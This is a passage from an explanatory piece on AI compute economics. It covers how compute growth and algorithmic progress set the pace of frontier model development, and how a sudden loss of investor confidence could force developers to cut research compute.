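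A developer with a constant share of the world's compute would therefore take about three years to make a gain that Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made in one. Better training methods would bring further gains. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, though they suspected that finding such algorithms might also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI also expects progress to slow but not stop.

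A sudden loss of confidence would be worse than a gradual slowdown. Companies with long leases would still owe rent, and some might fail. Their chips would pass to other owners, perhaps at low prices, and could keep running models. Surviving developers would have cheaper compute but less money for the next generation of data centers.

They would also have to decide what to cut. Heim cites reports that around 60% of developers' compute goes to research and development, and the rest to serving customers. Research brings in revenue later than serving customers does, if at all. A developer with that split could halve its research and development compute, and so cut its total by 30%, without turning customers away. Investors might welcome that, but it would delay the next model.
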